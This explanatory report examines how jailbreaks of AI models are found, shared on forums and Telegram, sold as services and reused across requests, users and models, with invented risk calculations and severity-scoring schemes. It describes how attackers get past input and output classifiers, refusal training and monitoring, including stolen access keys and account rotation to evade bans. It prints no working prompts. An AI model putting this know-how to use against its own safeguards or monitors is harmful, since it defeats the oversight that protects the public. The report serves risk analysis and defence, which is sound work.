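# Reuse and sharing of AI jailbreaks among attackers

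## What is a jailbreak, and what changes when attackers share one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to stop them from helping with activities such as writing malware, committing fraud or making weapons. The models usually refuse plain requests for such help, but a jailbreak puts the request in a form that they will answer. Finding a jailbreak can take a skilled person hours, but copying one may take minutes, so a single shared jailbreak can help many attackers who would not have found it themselves.

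Definitions of "jailbreak" differ slightly. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines it as user input intended to get around safety constraints, so a failed attempt still counts. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Only jailbreaks that work matter for estimating risk, so the second, narrower definition is the useful one for that purpose.

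In *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Business Standard, Kumari writes that jailbreaks are possible because of a conflict in how developers train models. Developers teach a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them, and the refusal training cannot cover every way of framing a request.

### The layers a request has to pass

Large developers put several protections, called safeguard layers, in series. Security engineers call this practice defence in depth. In its September 2026 account of preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. Anthropic's similar list for its Claude Fable 5 model includes classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller set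 for a hypothetical developer, which is convenient for following a request through the layers.

First, an input classifier, a separate AI system, sorts requests into harmful and harmless, rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the request and answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it.

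Developers train a model to refuse by showing it good responses to harmful requests, then reinforcing the responses that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies the weakness of this method in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): it changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A model that declines to write ransomware may still be able to write it.

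Classifiers have a different problem, which is deciding what to block, because attackers and defenders want to know many of the same things about computer security. Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5 and accepted that more users would be wrongly blocked. Some harmful requests will get through any classifier that doesn't block everything.

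These three layers check one exchange at a time. Monitoring follows an account over time and can detect patterns, such as a run of increasingly specific questions about one type of attack, even when no single question would trip a filter. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. The developer also checks identities, much as a bank does, to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and hard to scale, and that abusive patterns are hard to define without also flagging legitimate researchers.

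Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compare this to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The comparison is a good one, but a second engine helps only to the extent that whatever stopped the first leaves it running.

### Finding one and copying one

The finder of a jailbreak is the person who discovers that it works. A later user is anyone who gets it from the finder, directly or through others. The two need very different amounts of effort, and most published measurements are of the finder's effort.

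FAR.AI's tests are the most detailed. Timm and colleagues combined 67 building blocks, most of them from the public literature, code repositories and online communities, into complete attacks. In July 2026 they tried these attacks on four leading models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, though other testers use different thresholds.

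Testers using random combination found a universal jailbreak against xAI's Grok 4.5 for an average of about $58, and one against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one against either model, if one exists, would likely cost more than $14,000. These figures are the costs of searching with FAR.AI's own toolkit, and the post warns against reading them as market prices.

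Experts built universal attacks far more often than random assembly did. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the experts' 500 attacks were universal (77%), compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones (6.3%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 (46%) and 18 (1.8%). The experts did better mostly because they kept to a small set of building blocks that worked, while the random search also tried many that did nothing or weakened the attack. Both methods hit the same weak points, but the experts hit them more often. This knowledge is easy to pass on because someone who is told which combination works doesn't need the judgment to choose it.

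Jailbreaks have also become harder to find on some models. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours. This is real progress against people who search for jailbreaks, but it tells us much less about people who copy a working one, because they skip the search.

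How much this matters depends on how much effort attackers will put in, and Clymer and colleagues build their risk estimate around that question. Their typical attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They compare the time that safeguards add to such a person's task with the time the person is willing to give. As an invented example, suppose that finding a jailbreak for some model takes 40 hours, and that nine in ten would-be attackers give up after ten hours. As long as everyone has to search alone, the safeguards turn away at least those nine in ten. Then one persistent attacker posts a jailbreak that takes 15 minutes to copy. The model and its safeguards haven't changed, but an attacker who has seen the post and can use the jailbreak now needs only 15 minutes to get past them.

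A later user may also be less likely to be caught. Searching for a jailbreak produces failed attempts, which monitoring and account bans rely on, and someone who starts with a working jailbreak makes fewer of them. The evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose counts bans as part of the effort of evading safeguards by adding hours to the scores of testers who would have been banned.

Reusing a jailbreak is not always a matter of pasting it, though. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks rather than reusing them word for word, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of anything in wide circulation. In their account, the underlying mechanism carries over, but someone has to rebuild it in a new form. The later user's effort therefore ranges from almost none, for a recent ready-made jailbreak, to a fair amount, for an old one that survives only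 as an idea. A jailbreak also supplies only expertise in handling AI models. The later user still has to bring whatever else the crime requires, or get it from the model.

Two draft schemes for rating the severity of jailbreaks make the same distinction between the person who finds a jailbreak and those who use it later. Anthropic's draft, from July 2026, scores "discoverability", or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, separately from "ease of weaponization", which assumes the attacker already has the recipe. The Frontier Model Forum followed with a similar draft, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. It rates ease of discovery from zero, for a jailbreak that takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find, to three, for one that anybody can look up. Ease of deployment is scored separately,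 and a three means that a novice can use the jailbreak with little effort. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its discovery score from zero to three overnight, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed.

### Putting the layers into a tree

Risk analysts in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use two kinds of diagram to work out how likely a chain of failures is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI. An event tree follows one initiating event forward in time, branching at each protection according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, called the "top event", and traces it back to the combinations of basic failures that could produce it.

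A small example shows both, again with invented inputs. An imaginary company runs a chatbot with three layers: an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier. Each layer misses 10% of the harmful attempts that reach it. Over some period, people make 1,000 attempts to get a working script for an invoice fraud. The event tree follows them through:

| Layer | Attempts arriving | Stopped | Let through |
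|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Output classifier | 10 | 9 | 1 |

One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the three layers together stop 99.9% of attempts even though each is rather leaky. This is why defence in depth is attractive.

The fault tree for the same chatbot has "someone obtains the fraud script" at the top. Two sorts of junction connect it to the failures underneath. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything below it has failed. Each attacker's branch has one, because an attacker has to get past the input classifier and the refusal training and the output classifier. The probability at the gate is a product:

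0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

An OR gate passes a failure upward if anything at all below it has failed. It sits above the attackers' branches, because one successful attacker is enough to bring about the top event. The easy way to compute it is to take the chance that every attacker fails and subtract that from one. With n attackers who each make one attempt and each succeed with probability p, this gives

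1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the invented chatbot, each attacker's chance of success, p, is 0.001. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is about 1% with 10 attackers, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. An AND gate lowers the probability because every step must succeed, while an OR gate raises it because only one attacker has to. A barrier that works well against one person can therefore work poorly against a large group.

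Both calculations multiply probabilities, which needs a justification. An analyst can multiply the separate probabilities of two events to get the chance of both only if the events are independent, meaning that learning one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In general, the second probability has to be conditional, measuring how often the second layer fails on attempts that have already got past the first.

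Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of input and output filters, provides an example of a conditional figure. Kumari reports that 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. So about 5% of the prompts that the model alone would have answered also got past the filters (4.4 divided by 86). Because Anthropic tested the layers together, this figure doesn't require assuming that they fail independently, at least for that set of prompts. An analyst who has only a separate miss rate for each layer must make that assumption. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

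The chatbot example assumes independence twice. At the AND gate, it assumes the layers are independent, so an attempt that has beaten the input classifier is no more likely than any other to beat the refusal training and the output classifier. Sharing threatens this assumption because the jailbreaks worth passing on are the ones that have already beaten all three layers. At the OR gate, it assumes that one attacker's success doesn't change the others' chances, which stops being true once the successful attacker shares the method with them.

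## Who finds jailbreaks, and where are they shared and sold?

The people who find jailbreaks include government testers, hobbyists and criminals. What they do with a jailbreak depends partly on how hard it was to find. They might sell one that took experts a day, or keep it secret, but one that anyone could find in ten minutes isn't worth much to a buyer.

### How long the search takes

Some of the most useful public timings come from AISI, whose testers attack new models and work with developers to fix what they find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December of that year, gave three comparisons of how long the team had needed to break a model:

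| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, on the same model | about 10 minutes (other requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies attributes these gaps to investment. Some developers have added classifiers and training for a narrow set of biological requests and done much less for everything else. This is why a new model can look very robust in its developer's safety report while people on X are already posting toxic answers from it. Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to help much. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, models' scores on a general capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted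 attack.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the first comparison is even rougher because the team spent the ten minutes on the older model using a public attack it already knew. That figure is closer to the time needed to copy an attack than to find one, so the 40-fold rise in expert time partly reflects the change from copying to searching. A novice who had read about the same attack might have needed little more time than the experts did.

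These timings also apply only to models that the developer keeps on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals by changing its parameters, without needing a jailbreak. According to the talk's published summary, such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Testers can miss a jailbreak that someone else finds. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) had reported that someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

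### Amateurs and their favourites

Most people who post jailbreaks are amateurs. The best-documented account of them is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected prompts during ChatGPT's first year from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers chose the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and keeping those among the 20 largest results that had channels for collecting prompts.

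The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Their dataset has 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. Three people independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts into the two groups and agreed almost perfectly. They judged what kind of prompt each one was, not whether it worked, so the 1,405 include jailbreaks that didn't work.

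The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of them (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing, and they note that commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked at all. But 28 accounts kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest account shared 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models.

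The jailbreaks themselves spread just as unevenly. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, and these averaged two sources, two accounts and 42 days in circulation. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers think people probably repost and modify the jailbreaks that work and forget the rest. If so, the total number of jailbreaks online is a poor measure of risk, because a few of them account for most of the spread.

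Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for 62% to 100% of the jailbreaks each month. From September, more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts. A family of jailbreaks typically started on Reddit or Discord and reached these websites an average of 23 days later.

The move to websites may largely reflect the growth of one popular site, FlowGPT, rather than a general change in habits. FlowGPT supplied 405 of the 509 jailbreaks that came from websites, and another site, JailbreakChat, had stopped updating in May.

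Some Discord users resisted the spread. One jailbreak family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the surrounding comments, Shen and colleagues found people asking others not to repost the prompts on public platforms, so as to avoid detection. The true average delay is probably longer than 23 days, because the researchers could only measure it for jailbreaks that eventually surfaced somewhere they were looking. Any jailbreak that stayed inside a private group for the whole year isn't in the data.

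### Where sharing happens now

More recently, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence organisation Open Measures, told the technology news site IT Brew that each platform now has its own role in the jailbreak trade. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, newcomers discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, groups develop them together on Discord, and sellers go to the messaging app Telegram. X serves as advertising space that links to the other platforms, although Aliapoulios called this claim about X a subjective interpretation rather than a finding from data.

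People with no interest in crime also post jailbreaks on X. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many researchers publish there because a bug bounty, the usual official way to report a jailbreak, could bind them to silence indefinitely.

Free, ready-made jailbreaks seem to be getting scarcer on criminal forums. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that users asking for a Claude jailbreak were told that easy public prompts no longer exist. Other users said that Reddit had banned dedicated jailbreak forums, and that developing a new jailbreak is expensive because the AI company eventually closes the accounts involved. These complaints are fairly good evidence because the users had no obvious reason to flatter AI companies, and they fit AISI's longer timings. Copying continues, though, and Check Point Research also found a packaged jailbreak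 for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, circulating on forums with screenshots of malware it had supposedly produced.

New models still attract immediate attention. A week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (16 June 2026) reported discussions of alleged jailbreaks for the model. The security company had also seen offers on Telegram for jailbreaks of older Claude models. ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify its information independently, and an offer to sell a jailbreak doesn't prove that the seller has one that works.

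Anyone who studies jailbreak sharing by reading forums will see very little of the most capable attackers. Check Point Research's main example of advanced AI-written malware, a toolkit called VoidLink, looked at first like the work of a team. The company would not have learned that a single developer built it with a commercial AI tool if that developer hadn't left internal files exposed. Most forum users, by contrast, simply asked a model for malware as if typing into a search engine.

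### From tutorial to product

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how Trim, a Russian-speaking user of a cybercrime forum, both gave jailbreaks away and built a business on them. Maor works for Cato Networks, the security company that watched Trim on the forum. Trim's first post was a free tutorial with six methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. Maor dates it to 13 March 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the same research, gives 31 March. Trim said in the post that its purpose was to earn the forum's trust. Another user replied in technical detail to confirm that the methods worked.

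On 21 June, Trim returned with a product, an automated service that scans a website for security weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. The service uses Claude Opus 4.8, another company's model and 14 conventional scanning tools. Cato says the service's AI component builds on the techniques from the tutorial.

There is little evidence of sales, although Infosecurity Magazine describes this as selling a commercial platform. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners who could help make money from it. Maor reports no paying customers. The tutorial's claim that one of the methods works 90% of the time comes from Trim, who was trying to build a reputation on the forum. Maor calls the case a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow, but one seller is weak evidence for that. Cato sells protection against such attacks and benefits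 if readers believe this claim.

Other sellers have offered subscriptions. Enterprise Security Tech, also drawing on Cato's research, describes two that offered jailbroken models through Telegram chatbots and advertised to thousands of followers. Both used the name WormGPT, which began as a single product and is now a brand for this kind of tool. According to Check Point Research, earlier "dark LLM" services mostly failed to deliver what they promised.

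A paid service lets customers benefit from a jailbreak without seeing it or knowing how it works. The customer types an ordinary request, and the service adds the jailbreak, sends everything to the model, and returns the answer. Unlike someone who finds a posted prompt, the customer can't pass the jailbreak on or adapt it. They may not even know whether there is one, since the seller could instead be running an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

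Secrecy also makes jailbreaks harder for AI developers to patch. A developer can read a prompt posted on Reddit and start working on a patch the same day. If the prompt stays on a seller's server, the developer has to recognise it in its own traffic, or buy access to the service and try to work out the prompt from the results.

Account bans also work differently when attackers use a shared service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people want help writing phishing emails. If each of them uses a jailbreak from a forum on a personal account, the developer has 50 accounts to find, and each ban stops one person. If they all subscribe to a service that runs on three accounts, those accounts are probably conspicuous because so much harmful traffic passes through them, and banning all three cuts off all 50 customers. However, the seller can restore everyone's access with three new accounts.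 Trim's tutorial pointed readers to a reseller offering black-market access keys for Claude at $4 each.

Stolen access makes bans even less effective. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a criminal operation that searched specifically for other people's access keys to AI services, probably so that any later abuse would be traced to the legitimate account holder.

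### The Boko Haram report

Attackers can also teach each other jailbreaking directly, without a forum or a sale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking. The claim comes from a single study by Antonia Juelich, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The many outlets that have covered the claim all rely on Juelich's interviews, so their coverage doesn't strengthen it.

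HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest account of Juelich's 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described training sessions that foreign operatives ran between 2023 and 2025, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Members could ask the trainers for help when a model refused a request, and they switched to another account when a company blocked one.

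Both factions also set up dedicated AI teams of between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They sent questions to commanders or the AI team and got answers back, so a few trained people could serve a whole faction. This put the fighters in much the same position as customers of a jailbreak service.

The accounts come from two rival factions that received training through different contacts, which makes a jointly invented story less likely. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the study supports her own finding that terrorist groups mostly use AI for practical, everyday help. Her finding corroborates the general pattern but not the jailbreak training. She also said that such evidence is "not perfect" when it stands alone. Former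 members may misremember or exaggerate, and a person who asked a commander a question may not know how the answer was obtained.

It is reasonable to believe that the training happened, but the study offers much less evidence about how well it would work today. Most of the AI use it describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then. HSToday notes that Juelich didn't test whether the same tactics would get past the latest safeguards, or measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities. The report also argues that Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it routinely spreads technical skills among them. This is a plausible inference, but all 27 people interviewed came from Boko Haram.

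### How many of these people are attackers?

The most important number for estimating risk is a jailbreak's reach, the share of would-be attackers who have it at a given time. None of these sources measures reach, and the figures they do give can make it seem too high or too low.

Forum membership is much too high to use as a count of criminals. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in its first six months, according to Shen and colleagues, but most people who join such a forum are probably curious, bored or annoyed by refusals. IT Brew points out that breaking an AI company's rules can be legal, which is one reason researchers struggle to identify the criminals. Some criminals also don't need a jailbreak. Check Point Research found no sign of one in the operation that collected access keys, even though its operator used Claude for much of the technical work.

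Public posts, on the other hand, miss private sharing completely. Nobody reading forums in 2024 would have counted the commanders whom Juelich's interviewees described.

An invented example shows how large both errors can be. Suppose all 10,000 members of a forum read a jailbreak posted there, and 1% of them, or 100 people, are would-be attackers. If there are 1,000 would-be attackers in the world, reach is 10%. An analyst who counted every member as an attacker would overestimate the number of attackers reached by a factor of 100. Now suppose one of the 100 teaches the method to 200 other would-be attackers who never visit the forum. Reach triples to 30% without any change in activity on the forum.

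## How widely does one jailbreak work?

A jailbreak that many attackers have may still be of little use to them. Its usefulness depends on whether it works on one harmful request or hundreds, whether it works for anyone who pastes it or needs its finder's skill, and whether it works on one company's model or several. A jailbreak can be widely reusable in one of these ways without being so in another. The word "universal" causes confusion because it sounds as if it covers all three. AI researchers use it mainly for jailbreaks that work on many harmful requests, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one model.

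### Across requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours, from two lesser kinds. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A minor jailbreak works only on requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak much more strictly. It must turn a question into a new input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would, and the conversion must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Anthropic's definition has neither requirement.

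Suppose testers find a jailbreak that works on 90 of their 100 requests for help with cyberattacks. Graders give the answers an average score of 0.6, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Anthropic would call this jailbreak universal because it unblocks a wide range of capabilities, but Clymer and colleagues would not. It would also fail their test if the answers were perfect but an expert had to rework the prompt by hand for each request.

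FAR.AI's 75% threshold is less demanding than Clymer and colleagues' definition, but some of the jailbreaks it found went well beyond the threshold. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), attacks built by experts were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains at once.

A jailbreak that works on most requests may not be enough for a crime that takes several steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severe harm as a chain of successful steps, with safeguards placed along the whole chain. If an attacker needs answers to five requests, and a jailbreak works on 80% of them with failures occurring at random, the chance of getting all five answers is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Allowing one retry for each failed request raises this to about 82%, because each request then fails only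 4% of the time. But retrying doesn't help if the jailbreak never works on one of the steps.

### Universal jailbreaks found in 2026

AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was because of a configuration problem.

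AISI had similar success against the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working during long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also come close to meeting Clymer and colleagues' definition, because the jailbroken model appeared to keep its ability, with its scores on public hacking tests intact.

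OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI's success in every round suggests that there were more to find. OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip.

FAR.AI's failure to find one for GPT-5.6 Sol in July is consistent with this, because AISI's experts weren't limited to FAR.AI's toolkit. AISI also tested the model before launch, and by July OpenAI had mitigated the attacks it knew about. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that an attacker who only recombines public techniques will struggle, but much weaker evidence about what skilled specialists can do.

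As of early August 2026, there was no confirmed public report of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. Three days after the launch, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding one. The testers included AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that nobody had found one, and FAR.AI's search in July did not find one either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who list recent universal jailbreaks, mention only an alleged narrow one for Fable 5.

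There has been at least one public claim of a jailbreak, which an AI hacker made shortly after the launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying it, but it also had access to the evidence and has said that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A criminal who had already found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

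### Across users

A model responds to the text it receives, so in principle a copied prompt should work as well for a novice as for the person who found it. In practice, three things limit this.

Skill is the most obvious factor in how widely a jailbreak works. Some jailbreaks are a single block of text that a novice can copy. Others take a long conversation in which the user has to judge each answer and decide what to try next, and a novice can't copy that judgment.

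Whether a copied jailbreak works also depends on chance, because models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Kumari cites Microsoft's observation that a prompt may fail once and succeed when someone repeats or modifies it. If a jailbreak worked on a hypothetical 30% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, a user who tried it five times would have an 83% chance of at least one success. An unreliable jailbreak can therefore still be worth copying, although each failure gives the developer another chance to detect the attack through monitoring.

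Finally, a GPT-5.6 jailbreak that works on a trusted tester's account may get much less from an ordinary account, because OpenAI reserves the models' most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. Monitoring may also catch people who reuse a method that worked for its first user. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study and stop jailbreaks.

### Across models

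Transfer is the success of a jailbreak found on one model when someone uses it on another. It can be written as a conditional probability:

P(works on model B | works on model A)

The vertical bar means "given that". This number is informative only when compared with the overall probability that a jailbreak works on B, because many jailbreaks work on a weak model whether or not they have worked elsewhere.

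If researchers try 200 jailbreaks on two models, 40 might work on model A, 20 on model B, and 16 on both. A jailbreak picked at random would then have a 10% chance of working on B (20 of 200), but one that worked on A would have a 40% chance (16 of 40), which is four times as high. Transfer also depends on the direction. Of the 20 jailbreaks that work on B, 16 also work on A, so the transfer rate is 80% from B to A, compared with 40% from A to B.

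*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used an automated search on open-weight models to produce attacks that also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, though much better on some than on others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested attacks of this kind on 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently between models.

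Similarity between models seems to explain part of the variation. Zou and colleagues suspected that their attacks did best on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models they had used to find the attacks, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that represent harmless prompts internally in similar ways. Jailbreaks that were stronger on the first model also transferred better.

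This research is mostly about the models themselves, but attackers today also have to get past classifiers, which differ between companies and sometimes between similar models from the same company. OpenAI, for instance, describes new activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. These monitor a model's internal signals and can stop an answer partway through.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If those attacks include the 1,000 random ones, the 63 that were universal on Grok 4.5 and the 18 that were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the same set.

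Transfer from Grok to Gemini therefore can't have exceeded 29% (18 of 63), while transfer from Gemini to Grok could have been anywhere up to 100%. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, only about one attack would be universal on both (6.3% of 18). The totals alone don't show the actual overlap.

None of the 63 attacks that were universal on Grok were universal on Claude Fable 5. If those 63 are a fair sample of what the toolkit can produce, probably fewer than 5% of its universal attacks on Grok would be universal on both models. Some of the 63 may still have worked on a few individual requests, and an attacker who adapted them to Claude Fable 5 might have done better.

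Poor transfer also protects people less than it might seem. As FAR.AI's press release points out, someone refused by one model can try another. An attacker with a working jailbreak for Grok 4.5 doesn't need it to work on Fable 5 unless the crime requires something only Fable 5 can do.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Severity schemes from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum are meant to help developers decide how urgently to respond to a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic's July draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, whose Version 1.0 appeared in November, is very similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that the company helped write the framework. Both schemes cover only cyberattacks and rate each jailbreak on four axes.

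**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Anthropic gives its top score of 4 for expert-level output, or for help that significantly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the model produces many outputs and an expert has to pick out the ones that work. In Version 1.0, where every axis runs from 0 to 3, a 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

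If a finding scores zero on this axis, Anthropic's draft rates it CJS-0 without scoring the other three. Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, which led to the model's suspension in June, would probably have received that rating. It got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. However, Anthropic wrote both the scale and this account of the evidence.

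**Breadth** is the number of different tasks or targets a jailbreak works on. The Forum calls it capability scope. Anthropic gives a zero to a technique that works on only one vulnerability. In Version 1.0, a technique gets a 3 only if it works without specific redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

**Ease of weaponization**, called ease of deployment in Version 1.0, is how little work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack. It takes into account the skill needed with AI models, but hacking skill falls under capability gain. A jailbreak can therefore be easy to use and still interest only experts.

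Anthropic gives its highest **discoverability** score to techniques that are public or so easy to find that they are effectively public. It gives a zero to techniques that take months of specialist work and to those that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

In both schemes, the axis scores add up to an overall rating. Anthropic treats this rating as a minimum, which assessors may raise if, for example, the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, or a single output is dangerous enough by itself. The Forum is taking comments on Version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

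### One finding, scored three times

The effect of sharing is easiest to see with an invented jailbreak for an imaginary model. A tester finds it after months of expensive work and reports it privately. It unlocks two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and the model performs as well as it would without safeguards, but using the technique takes some practice. Later, someone publishes a description, and somebody else then releases a script that does the difficult part automatically. Under Version 1.0, the scores might be:

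| Axis | Reported privately | Description published | Script released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 12) | 7 | 10 | 12 |

A jailbreak gets the same things from the model after someone publishes it and turns it into a script as it did before. Publication makes it available to people who couldn't have found it themselves, and the script makes it usable by people who couldn't have followed the published description.

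A jailbreak's score can also fall without any change to the jailbreak, because both schemes measure how much capability it adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

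Breadth measures reuse across requests, while ease of weaponization and discoverability together measure reuse across users. Neither scheme scores transfer between models, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model can get the same score as one that works on five companies' models.

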